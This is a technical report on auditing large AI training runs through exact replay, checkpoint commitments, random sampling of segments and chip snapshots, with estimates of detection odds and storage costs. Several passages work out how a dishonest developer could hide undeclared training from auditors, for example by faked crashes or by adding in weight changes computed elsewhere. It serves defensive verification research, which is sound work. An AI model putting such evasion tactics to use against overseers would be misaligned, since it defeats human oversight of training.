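Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical weights from different GPUs. The trainer does its arithmetic in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually makes them identical. But occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down, and the two runs diverge again. The trainer therefore logs whether the auditor should round each value up, round it down or round it as usual.

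With these logs, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types. The tests covered full training of ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuning of GPT-2, with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The logs would be a problem at a larger scale. For GPT-2 they took up at least 18 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. If the 400-billion-parameter model logged no more per token than GPT-2, the example run would produce about half a terabyte of logs per step, or every five seconds. Because almost none of the entries are needed, Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which ones matter. They also leave distributed training, where many chips share the work, to future research.

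A dishonest trainer could choose its rounding directions to get a model it prefers. But it could choose only among the models that the declared data can produce with a few values rounded differently, so Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it could not plant a particular backdoor this way.

Their scheme also settles disputes. The auditor repeats the training and, like the trainer, puts hashes of the checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the two roots match, the audit is over. If not, the two parties compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the last checkpoint on which they agree. A judge then repeats only the training from that checkpoint to the next. As described, the scheme requires the auditor to repeat the whole run, which would be far too expensive for the example run. But the same search works inside a single replayed segment. If the developer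 has committed to a hash of every step, ten comparisons can find the first disputed step among 1,000, and the judge repeats about five seconds of training, or the equivalent on a smaller cluster.

### Fixing the order of the sums

The more direct way to make runs repeatable is to do every sum in a fixed order, which makes some processors wait for others. In FlashAttention-3, widely used software for attention, the deterministic mode slows the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, rearranged the work to reduce this waiting, which made the calculation up to 1.28 times faster and a complete layer about 5% faster on average. They report that the 5% matches their internal experience on thousands of GPUs. They also say that industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice, because engineers can diagnose a failing run more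 easily if they can repeat it exactly. Some large developers may therefore already be accepting much of the slowdown for their own reasons.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much deterministic training slows Llama 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on eight H100 GPUs. They chose a deterministic version of each operation instead of turning on the training software's general deterministic mode. Training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Slowdowns of this size would add one to five days to the example run.

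Making training deterministic can slow it much more when GPUs split up individual matrices (tensor parallelism), because the GPUs in one machine then have to add up their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fastest way to do this is not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and that the deterministic alternatives lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the better alternative could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, though in practice it might add much less because chips can compute and communicate at the same time. They propose a summing routine that would avoid the loss, but it is still only a design.

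*ReplayAudit* reports a much larger slowdown for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Deterministic training with record-keeping took 13.4% longer with sequences of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer with 2,048. Almost all of this came from the deterministic arithmetic, while hashing the training state at every step added less than 1%. At 2,048 tokens, the slowdown was about 30 times what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. The two studies used different GPUs and kinds of training, so it's hard to say how much determinism would slow a frontier developer's training. Both found a larger slowdown with longer sequences.

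Donaghy and colleagues went furthest and made an entire pretraining run reproducible on different kinds of hardware. Their model, OPEN-1B, has 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens over about a month, on 48 GPUs. Their software fixes the order of every sum, including the sums between machines, and imitates the least capable chip wherever chips differ. It also keeps the data in the same order however many GPUs are used. An auditor can therefore repeat any step on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, by doing the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

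Training ran about five times slower than with optimized standard software, even with 8-bit arithmetic to speed it up. At that rate, the example run would take 300 days. The model also ended up somewhat worse at predicting text than a comparison model trained in ordinary precision.

| Work | Training | Hardware that can repeat it | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 from scratch; fine-tuning of GPT-2 | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20–40% |
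| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Llama 7B on eight GPUs | Same type of GPU | 1.6–8.2% |
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters | Same type of GPU and same software | 13.4–49.9% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining at 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | About five times slower |

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Hawkeye* that doesn't slow the developer down. They worked out how NVIDIA chips round and order the additions in a matrix multiplication, and wrote a program that reproduces the result exactly on an ordinary processor. The program worked for three generations of GPU and three number formats. Matrix multiplications make up most but not all of the arithmetic in training, and the sums whose order depends on timing would still need a fixed order.

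### An audit with exact replay

*ReplayAudit* (November 2026) is an example of a sampled audit with exact replay. Its 2,100 matching steps came from fine-tuning three models: 900 steps each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 for Qwen2.5-14B. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights.

For the audit, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three violations: a false loss at step 19, a false report of how far the weights moved at step 35, and a skipped weight update at step 51. Once the records were final, the verifier drew ten steps at random. The first seven it checked were fine. The eighth was step 35, where the record gave a movement of zero but the replay gave about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the run. By then it had replayed 34 steps,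 some of them more than once, in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. A separate check of step 51 also exposed the skipped update, which the random audit had stopped before reaching.

The verifier picked most of its steps from the 15% where the reported loss or weight movement looked most unusual. This helped catch changed learning rates but made skipped updates harder to catch. In 200-step runs, the unusual 15% contained 9 of the 15 steps where the researchers had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, with budgets set using knowledge of where the violations were, this targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% for changed learning rates but added 38% for skipped updates. None of these trials added training text, so they didn't test whether undeclared data would make a step look unusual. A developer could also report false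 values to make a step look normal, although replaying that step would expose them.

### What an exact match establishes

With bit-exact replay, a verifier would catch 500 undeclared tokens in a 1,000-step segment as readily as 5 billion. Even one extra document changes the gradient for a very large number of weights, and at least one of those weights will almost certainly round differently. If none did, the extra data would still go undetected only if Adam's running averages also came out unchanged.

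The tolerance therefore no longer limits the length of a segment, although longer segments still hold more data and take more compute to replay. The developer can hide only what it put into segments that nobody replays.

An exact match also requires the verifier to repeat the developer's sums in the same order, and in a frontier run those sums span thousands of chips. A trusted cluster would have to either use the same arrangement of chips or do each chip's work in turn, as the auditors of OPEN-1B do. With a hundredth of the original computing power, repeating one 86-minute segment would take about six days.

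### Open problems at frontier scale

The largest models in these tests are far smaller than the example run's model. The 14-billion-parameter test trained only LoRA weights, and the model in the full pretraining run had 1.6 billion parameters. ByteDance's remark about thousands of GPUs is encouraging, but it is about the speed of deterministic training, not whether an outsider could repeat the run.

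Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. A tiny rounding difference could send a token to a different expert, so small errors might grow faster than in other models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the communication between experts was deterministic in their tests. They still list mixtures of experts as an open problem, because a verifier would need a record of the routing decisions and a fixed rule for ties.

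Mixed hardware also makes training harder to repeat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that each GPU design adds, rounds and handles tiny numbers in its own way, and that someone currently has to work out the rules for each by hand. OPEN-1B solves this with software that runs several times slower. A run spread over several data centres raises further problems because different parties may control different parts of the network.

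Silent hardware errors, in which a chip occasionally produces a wrong result without reporting a fault, may be the hardest problem for an honest developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate one such error every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which comes to roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each error changed the weights, 100 errors would affect about 10% of the example run's 1,000 segments, and 1,000 errors would affect about 63%. A verifier that replayed ten segments of an honest run would then find between one and six mismatches on average.

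Tracing a mismatch to a single step would narrow the possible causes, but an accidental bit flip can look the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want statistical tests that tell the two apart, but these would first require good data on how current chips fail. Until such tests exist, the verifier has to excuse some unexplained mismatches, and a developer could hide a few undeclared steps among them.

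## How often should checkpoints be committed?

If replay is exact, a developer can hide undeclared data only in segments that the verifier never replays. The chance of detection is then the chance that the verifier samples at least one segment containing undeclared data. The checkpoint interval affects this chance because it determines both the total number of segments and how many of them a given amount of undeclared data occupies.

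### The odds of drawing a tampered segment

Suppose the commitments divide a run into m segments, and the developer has used undeclared data in a of them. The verifier replays q different segments, chosen at random, and every replay of a tampered segment exposes it. There are C(m, q) equally likely selections, where C(m, q) is the number of ways to choose q things out of m. The developer escapes only if all q segments come from the m − a honest ones, which is true of C(m − a, q) selections. So

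chance of detection = 1 − C(m − a, q) ÷ C(m, q)

This is the exact version of the earlier bound from *SciCheck*. It is slightly higher because the verifier never replays the same segment twice.

In the example run, a replay budget of 1% is 10,000 steps, or about 14 hours on the original cluster. Suppose the developer trains on undeclared text for 10,000 consecutive steps (150 billion tokens), starting exactly at a commitment. With a commitment every 1,000 steps, the run has 1,000 segments. The developer has tampered with 10 of them, and the verifier replays 10. The chance of missing all the tampered segments is 990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × 981/991, or about 90%. The other rows of this table differ only in the interval.

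| Interval (steps) | Segments in the run | Tampered segments | Replayed segments | Chance of detection | Tokens in one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 150 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 15 billion |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 64% | 1.5 billion |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 150 million |

The verifier does the same amount of training in every row. With long intervals between checkpoints, it can check only one or a few long stretches, and probably none of them will have been tampered with. Shorter intervals let it check many short stretches spread across the run, and a tampered stretch of 10,000 steps is very likely to contain at least one.

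If a verifier replays a randomly drawn fraction b of the training segments, its chance of detecting L consecutive tampered steps is approximately 1 − (1 − b)^(L/n), where n is the number of steps between checkpoints. For a 90% chance of catching 10,000 tampered steps with a 1% replay budget, the developer would have to commit a checkpoint about every 43 steps, or every four minutes. If the verifier only needed to catch tampering ten times as long, every 430 steps would be enough.

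This example assumes that the 10,000 steps line up with the commitments, because a developer that knows the schedule can arrange that. If the steps started halfway through a segment, they would span one more segment. That would double the developer's risk from 1% to 2% at the longest interval in the table, but hardly change it at the shorter intervals.

By the deterrence rule given earlier, committing checkpoints every 10,000 steps deters the developer only if the loss from being caught is at least 99 times the gain from cheating. At 1,000 steps the loss must be a little over nine times the gain, and at 100 steps about 0.6 times. A regulator whose penalties are modest therefore has a strong reason to ask for frequent commitments.

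Shorter segments should also make silent hardware errors less of a problem. At the error rates estimated earlier, between 10% and 63% of an honest run's 1,000-step segments would fail an exact replay, but only 0.1% to 1% of its 10-step segments would. With 1,000 replays of 10 steps each, the verifier would find between one and ten accidental mismatches. A tampered stretch of 10,000 steps would also produce about ten, but all within the same 14 hours of training, whereas accidental errors would presumably be scattered over the 60 days. Nobody seems to have tested this on real error data, and a faulty chip that stayed in use for a day could also produce a cluster.

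### When the undeclared data fits in one segment

Shorter intervals stop helping once all the undeclared data fits inside one segment. With a = 1 the formula reduces to q/m, which is the replay budget. In the example run that is 1% whether the developer commits every 10,000 steps or every step. Shorter intervals create more segments and the verifier replays more of them, but only one contains undeclared data.

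Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state the same limit for their own design. They calculate that with 1,000 audited steps, a run with 1% bad steps would have about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. The chance of catching a single well-placed bad step would be only about 1,000 divided by the number of steps in the run. They call this "detection-grade" checking, as opposed to proof that the whole run was honest.

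The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models would fill 20 steps of the example run. If the developer runs those steps consecutively, the chance of detection is 1% with a commitment every 1,000 steps, 2% with one every 10 steps and 18% with one at every step. Even with a commitment at every step, the verifier would need to replay 3.4% of the run for a 50% chance of detection, and 11% for a 90% chance. If the developer scattered the 20 steps over the run, each would fall in a different segment, and the chance would be 18% at any of these intervals. Committing more often therefore removes the developer's advantage from running the undeclared steps together, but for a given replay budget it cannot raise the chance of detection above the chance for 20 separate steps.

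That calculation assumes the undeclared steps replace declared ones. The developer could instead pause between two commitments, run 20 extra steps on hidden text, and continue with the declared batches. Only one segment would then contain undeclared data, however short the interval, and the chance of drawing it would be back at 1%.

The extra steps take time, though, about 104 seconds for twenty of them. If the developer sends a hash every 1,000 steps, the gap between hashes grows from 86 minutes to 88, which nobody would notice. If it sends one at every step, the gap grows from about five seconds to nearly two minutes. Baker and colleagues list constraints of this kind among the things a verifier could check. For example, the developer could be required to share intermediate results more often, which proves that the results existed by a certain time. Large runs also stop for ordinary reasons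 such as failed machines, so a late hash could be a reason to replay that segment but not proof of extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a stricter check, in which devices watch the traffic between machines. Every training step involves a known number of exchanges, so extra steps would show up as extra exchanges.

A developer with spare machines could avoid the delay by training a copy of the model on the hidden text elsewhere and adding the resulting weight change to the main run in one step. The weights would then move unusually far in that step. If the hidden training amounted to 20 normal steps, the movement would be roughly 5 to 21 times as large as in neighbouring steps, depending on how much the steps pushed in the same direction. Over a 1,000-step segment, the same addition would increase the movement by only 1% or 2%. The weight-change test that Choi and colleagues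 used should therefore be far more sensitive at short intervals, if someone computes the distance while both sets of weights still exist. A developer could report a false distance, but replaying that segment would expose it.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about "glueing", in which a developer presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run. The record is wrong only at the joins, which random sampling would probably miss, so they recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment instead.

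### Committing often without storing everything

In the older designs, every commitment means another stored state. Jia and colleagues, who introduced the checkpointing interval as a setting, calculate the size of a proof as the number of training steps divided by the interval, times the size of the model. A longer interval saves storage but can make the check less accurate. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which describes a scheme for checking training on a blockchain, has the same trade-off, since recording more often takes more of the trainer's storage but less computation. In the example run, storing a state every 10 steps would produce 100,000 states that take up 480 petabytes, while their hashes would take up 3.2 megabytes.

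The developer might therefore commit to a hash every 10 steps and keep a full state only every 1,000. If the verifier draws its segments after the run, the developer will have to recreate most of the segments' starting states by retraining.

That takes a surprising amount of computing. Between two kept states lie 100 segments of 10 steps, and the verifier draws each with a probability of 1%. A segment has to be recomputed if the verifier draws it or any later segment before the next kept state. For the last of the 100 segments the chance is 1%, for the one before it 1 − 0.99², and for the first one 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The average over all 100 is

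(1/100) × Σ (1 − 0.99ⁿ) for n = 1 to 100 ≈ 0.37

So a check with a nominal budget of 1% requires recomputing about 37% of the run, which would occupy the original cluster for 22 days. The same calculation gives the amount of recomputation for other choices.

| Full state kept every | Storage | Share of the run to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 480 petabytes | 1% |
| 100 steps | 48 petabytes | 5% |
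| 1,000 steps | 4.8 petabytes | 37% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.48 petabytes | 90% |

If the verifier sampled only segments that begin at a retained checkpoint, it would not have to recompute their starting states. However, the developer would then know in advance which 99% of its steps would never be checked, and would put the undeclared data there.

A better solution is to draw segments unpredictably during the run, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, while the recent states are still on disk. With a hash every 10 steps and a verifier that replays 1% of the run, the developer would keep about 1,000 starting states, or 4.8 petabytes. That is the same storage as keeping one state every 1,000 steps, but nobody has to recompute anything beyond the 1%.

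The verifier must wait for the hash of a segment's ending state before drawing that segment. If the draw came after the hash of the starting state but before the hash of the ending state, the developer would learn that the next 10 steps were going to be checked and could run them honestly. The developer must therefore keep at least the starting state until the draw. If the verifier drew once every 1,000 steps, the developer would need room for about 100 states at a time, or 480 terabytes, and would have to write 4.8 terabytes every 52 seconds. Bandwidth would be a bigger problem than space. For exact replay, the verifier needs only the hash of the ending state, but replay with a tolerance requires the state itself, which doubles the 4.8 petabytes.

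The disadvantage is that checking a segment the verifier did not draw now takes much more computation. Suppose a whistleblower says, a year later, that the developer used hidden data on a particular afternoon. The nearest earlier state that survives is on average about 1,000 steps before that segment, so the verifier has to redo about 100 times as much training as it would to replay a drawn segment. In about 5% of cases the gap is longer than 3,000 steps. On a trusted cluster with a hundredth of the original computing power, 1,000 steps take six days, which is practical for one allegation but not for many. This also works only if the hardware reproduces training exactly, which requires deterministic training, and that is slower.

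### SciCheck: committing one epoch at a time

*SciCheck* (Nguyen et al., November 2026) tested a version of this idea with a system for scientists who need to show that they trained a model as they said. The tests used three kinds of small network: one to pick out particle collisions of interest in physics data, one to tell cats from dogs, and one to compress and restore images of handwritten digits. Each network went through its data 25 times, and the verifier replayed 10 segments of 50 steps each.

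For the physics network with 300,000 parameters, keeping every checkpoint until the check would have taken 2,312 megabytes, while deleting undrawn checkpoints after each pass took at most 140 megabytes. For the cats and dogs network, the figures were 292 and 60 megabytes. The saving comes from deleting checkpoints after each of the 25 passes, so a pretraining run with a single pass would need the shorter windows mentioned earlier to save storage.

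The experiments agree fairly well with the sampling formula. In one attack, the trainer skipped the last part of training and repeatedly committed the same old checkpoint. When it skipped 10% of the steps, the upper bound on the pass rate was 35%, and between 31% and 49% of runs passed, depending on the network. When it skipped 30%, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. The 49% comes from 22 of 45 runs of the cats and dogs network. In 21 of those 22, the verifier hadn't drawn any of the skipped segments. In the other, it drew the one segment in which training stopped partway. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were real, so the replay error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance was that loose because GPUs do not exactly repeat some image-processing operations.

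Statistics that the trainer reported about its own run could not replace the replays. Nguyen and colleagues tested three detectors on these statistics. When the trainer filled in the skipped part of a run with slightly altered copies of real statistics, none of the detectors did much better than chance at telling such runs from honest ones.

They also point out weaknesses in their design, two of which matter at any scale. The verifier makes a fixed number of draws, and the trainer learns the result after every pass. After the last draw, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. With 10 draws spread over the 1,000 segments of the example run, the last draw would on average come a little over five days before the end of training, leaving enough time to train on more than a trillion tokens. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding whether to check each segment separately, with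 a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't use past draws to predict future ones. The number of replays then varies a little. For 100,000 segments at 1% each, the verifier should expect 1,000 replays, give or take about 30.

The other weakness is that the protocol, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, doesn't link the committed segments together, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. This can be fixed using only the hashes, by requiring each segment's ending state to be the next one's starting state and the last ending state to be the released model. *OVIG* has this built in, because the developer commits to a single ordered list of states and neighbouring segments share the state between them.

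*SciCheck* was demonstrated only on very small models. The researchers did not build the public ledger that would hold the commitments, and they drew the segments at the start of each run instead of during it. They tested unauthorized data only in the form of deliberately wrong labels or altered images. Checking a submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains its own reference model. The replays took a tiny part of that time, and on their own they did about as well as the whole system.

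### Hashes at every step and a window of 100

For models about the size of the one in the example run, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing at every training step. The developer would hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, such as the layer's inputs and outputs. Each step's hashes would go into a chain where every new entry is a hash that includes the previous entry, so the verifier's signature on the last entry would fix the whole sequence. The researchers estimate that the hashing would slow training by 0.5% to 1.5%, though an early version of the program slowed it by 1.6% to 3.3%. They also design cryptographic proofs that would let a verifier check the hashed values without seeing them.

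The verifier bases its random choices on a secret number, the audit seed. It picks the seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. After training ends and the verifier has signed the chain, it reveals the seed, and a fixed rule turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and values to check. The developer cannot learn the list in time to work around it. Because the verifier cannot change the list after committing to the seed, the developer also knows that the verifier did not pick the steps to target something in particular.

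The developer keeps a rolling window of the weights from the last 100 steps. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, so the window needs about 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this modest compared with the storage that such clusters already have. If the verifier asks about a step inside the window, the developer loads the weights for that step and reruns the batch.

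The weights alone are enough for this forward pass, which shows what the model computed from the declared batch. Repeating the update also requires Adam's two running averages. Without that step, a developer could process the declared batch, commit honestly to the intermediate values, and then mix in a gradient from a hidden batch before changing the weights. The forward pass on the declared batch would still match, and only repeating the update would show that the declared batch doesn't explain the change in the weights. At the sizes used for the example run, a window with the full training state would take up about 490 terabytes, six times as much as the weights alone.

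A hundred steps is also a short time, less than nine minutes in the example run. If the steps to check were drawn after the whole run, as with the single audit seed, almost all the weights would be gone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognize this and say that checking arbitrary steps afterwards requires either keeping everything or recomputing from permanent checkpoints, together with a committed record of the optimizer, the data position, the random seeds and the order of the sums. Otherwise each window needs its own audit. The verifier commits to a separate seed before the window starts, the developer fixes its hashes when the window closes, and the verifier reveals the seed only after that. The developer must then respond to the audit before it deletes the data.

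If the developer fails to produce an item the verifier has drawn, or produces it late, the developer fails the audit and the verifier does not draw a replacement. Otherwise, a developer that had tampered with the drawn step could report a broken disk and hope that the next draw landed on a step it had not tampered with. The rule is harsh on honest developers, whose disks also break, and would probably require them to keep a second copy of every window.

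The hashes at every step also allow a check that takes much less compute than replay. The values that enter the first layer depend directly on the batch, so the verifier can request a few of them and check whether they match the committed dataset. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps used text from outside the dataset, and the chance of detection after Q checks is 1 − α^(−Q). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance of detection takes 2 checks if the developer used ten times the declared data, 7 if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more.

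They use the formula for rules on the total computing power of a run, where the violations are large. It gives much less assurance about filtered text. Adding 300 million tokens to the example run's 15 trillion increases the total by 0.002%, and the verifier would have to check more than 200,000 of the million steps for a 99% chance of checking at least one of the 20 affected steps. The check also depends on the developer committing to the values from the hidden batches. If the developer left those values out and only added the batches' gradients, the inputs would look normal.

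### Splitting steps by layer

A segment can also cover only some of the model's layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. The system divides the training record into blocks, each covering a group of layers for a group of steps, for example 4 layers for 3 steps. The company stores and hashes only the data that crosses a block's edges: the weights and optimizer state at its first and last step, and the activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) and gradients at its lowest and highest layer. A protected area of an ordinary processor can then repeat a single block without holding the whole model.

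Jin and colleagues point out that smaller blocks improve the customer's odds at the same sampling rate, for the same reason that shorter segments do. In principle, smaller blocks could help even more than shorter segments. If hidden data affects the weight update in every layer, a verifier with a 1% budget could check a tenth of the layers in a tenth of the steps, and would have a 10% chance of catching even a single tampered step. This works when the developer secretly adds gradients. If the developer instead replaces the declared batch and records the resulting activations faithfully, the blocks in the middle of the model will be consistent with one another. The mismatch will appear only at the bottom, where the text enters, and at the top, where the model's predictions are compared with the text, so the verifier would have to sample those blocks more often.

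This method is hard to use for frontier pretraining because it requires so much storage. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about the size of the model in the example run, represents each token between layers by 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the 15 million tokens in one step of the example run produce about 490 gigabytes of activations at a single boundary, and the gradients take up as much again. If the layers were split into ten groups, the nine boundaries between them would produce about 9 terabytes in each five-second step, nearly twice the size of a full training state. The method is better suited to fine-tuning, which uses far smaller batches.

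### Fixed schedules and random snapshots

In all these designs, the developer's own software decides what to hash. The verifier can check that the hashed states follow from one another, but not that they are the states the chips were working on. Shavit proposes that the chips make the record instead. Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would occasionally pause the chip briefly, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to storage, and save a hash of the copy where the developer cannot change it. An inspector could later read the hash and ask the developer for the matching weights and the training transcript that produced them.

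The chips have to take snapshots at random moments. If the developer knew when a snapshot was coming, it could load harmless weights just before and put the real ones back just after. With random snapshots, it would have to keep the harmless weights in memory all the time, which would leave no room for the real training. In Shavit's design, every clock cycle has a small chance of triggering a snapshot, so no moment is safer for cheating than another.

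The frequency can be low. Shavit works with 0.1 snapshots a day, or one every ten days for each chip, because every snapshot interrupts the chip and may hold up all the others that work on the same run. What makes this enough is that a large run uses many chips, and the inspector needs to find only one that recorded it. The number of chips to inspect in each round is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a·T·C)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

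Here p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, H the number of operations in the training run, and a the number of operations one chip performs per day. T is the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, f the number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ the number of days between rounds of inspection.

The formula has the same structure as the one for segments. A run of H operations that lasts T days needs at least H ÷ (a·T) chips, which is a share of H ÷ (a·T·C) of the developer's chips. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot between two rounds. With 0.1 snapshots a day and 30 days between rounds, this chance is 95%. Multiplying it by the share of chips that took part gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, and the logarithms give the number of chips needed for at least one hit. The last factor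 accounts for a long run going through several rounds.

For example, Google used 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations to train its language model PaLM in 2022. Training it in 30 days would require at least 987 NVIDIA H100 chips. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, 0.99% of them took part, and 0.94% both took part and hold a snapshot. The inspector has to examine 245 chips a month, or about 2,980 a year, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of that 0.94%.

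| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year if the developer owns 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if it owns 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (a hypothetical larger model) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps a developer avoid detection, because the run then goes through more rounds of inspection. The numbers in the last column are close to what monitoring the whole world would require. Shavit estimates that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching every run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate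 dates from 2023, and the number of inspections needed rises as chips get faster, because a run of a given size then uses fewer of them.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations, because a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove that the developer continued past the limit. The firmware also has to locate the weights in memory and distinguish training from other work on the same chips, such as climate modeling. Shavit has no complete solution to the second problem and would exempt some chips until there is one.

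These inspections look for large runs that break a rule, whether or not the developer declared them. The snapshots could also support the replay of a declared run. If the example run used 10,000 chips and each took a snapshot every ten days, the cluster would produce one about every 86 seconds, or every 17 steps. Each snapshot covers only a small part of the model, and checking it against the transcript still means replaying from the last committed state. The snapshots therefore don't raise the odds of drawing a tampered segment, but they make it harder to commit to a clean run while the chips train something else. A replay that stops at a snapshot's step has to reproduce the weights that were in that chip's memory, and the developer could not have known the step beforehand.

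## What does it cost to store and move checkpoints?

Developers already save full training states because large runs crash. When a GPU or a network link fails, the training program stops, loads the most recent saved state and repeats every step since then. A verifier can use the same files, so most of the added storage cost comes from keeping states that the developer would otherwise overwrite.

### How often developers already save

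Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeating lost steps. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the best compromise. Let M be the average time between failures, T the time between saves, δ the time training pauses for each save, and R the time a restart takes. For each failure, the developer loses

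lost time = (M/T)·δ + T/2 + R

Between two failures the developer saves M/T times, and each save costs δ. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work. The restart time does not depend on T. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

T = √(2·δ·M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who refined it in 2006. Suppose each save pauses the example run for one minute and a failure occurs every three hours. The best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, which is about 220 steps. Pauses and repeated work then each waste about 5% of the time. Saving only every 1,000 steps would waste 24% on repeated work alone, so this developer would already save more often than a verifier who wanted a state every 1,000 steps would require.

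The rule is only a rough guide because it assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and are far apart compared with the time a save takes. As Saxena and colleagues stress, it counts only the time training is paused, because most of the saving happens in the background. With a one-second pause, the best interval for the example run falls to 147 seconds, or 28 steps. Storage speed would then be the limit, because the developer would have to write 33 gigabytes per second.

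Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent figures for a run with a model of similar size. The company trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days. It saved a full state of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes. Each interval covered about 12.6 billion tokens, slightly less than a 1,000-step segment of the example run. The run recovered from 103 interruptions, or one every 4.7 hours. At that failure rate, the Young–Daly rule gives a 13-minute interval if each save pauses training for about 17 seconds. Reflection describes the overhead of its background saves as negligible.

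Smaller clusters fail less often, so their operators can save less often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster during the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Runs ended abnormally about every 56 hours, and writing a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds. During pretraining, the team saved every 2.2 hours, about three times the interval the rule gives.

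A failure every three hours is realistic for a cluster as large as the example run would need. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, a run that *MoFa* (2025) uses as an example. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91% chance that GPU faults alone will stop a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs within three hours.

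To recover from a crash, a developer needs only the latest intact checkpoint. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one, because a fault can occur during a save or be discovered only later. Older checkpoints can safely be overwritten, but some developers keep them. Lablup counted 523 saves of about 1.3 terabytes each, or about 680 terabytes in total. Over the same period, the cluster's used storage grew by about 510 terabytes, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. For a developer that already keeps old checkpoints, retaining them for a verifier would add little to its costs.

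### Crashes as cover for extra steps

Crashes also make it easier to hide undeclared training. A typical restart took Reflection about an hour, including the time to get the cluster back to full speed. In an hour, the example run completes almost 700 steps and trains on about 10 billion tokens. A developer could report a crash that never happened and spend the hour training on undeclared text.

The verifier could respond by replaying the first segment after every reported crash. The starting state is already on disk, since the run resumes from it. At Reflection's failure rate, the 60-day example run would crash about 300 times. With commitments every 100 steps, these replays would take 3% of the run, compared with the 1% replay budget in earlier examples. With commitments every 10 steps, they would take 0.3%.

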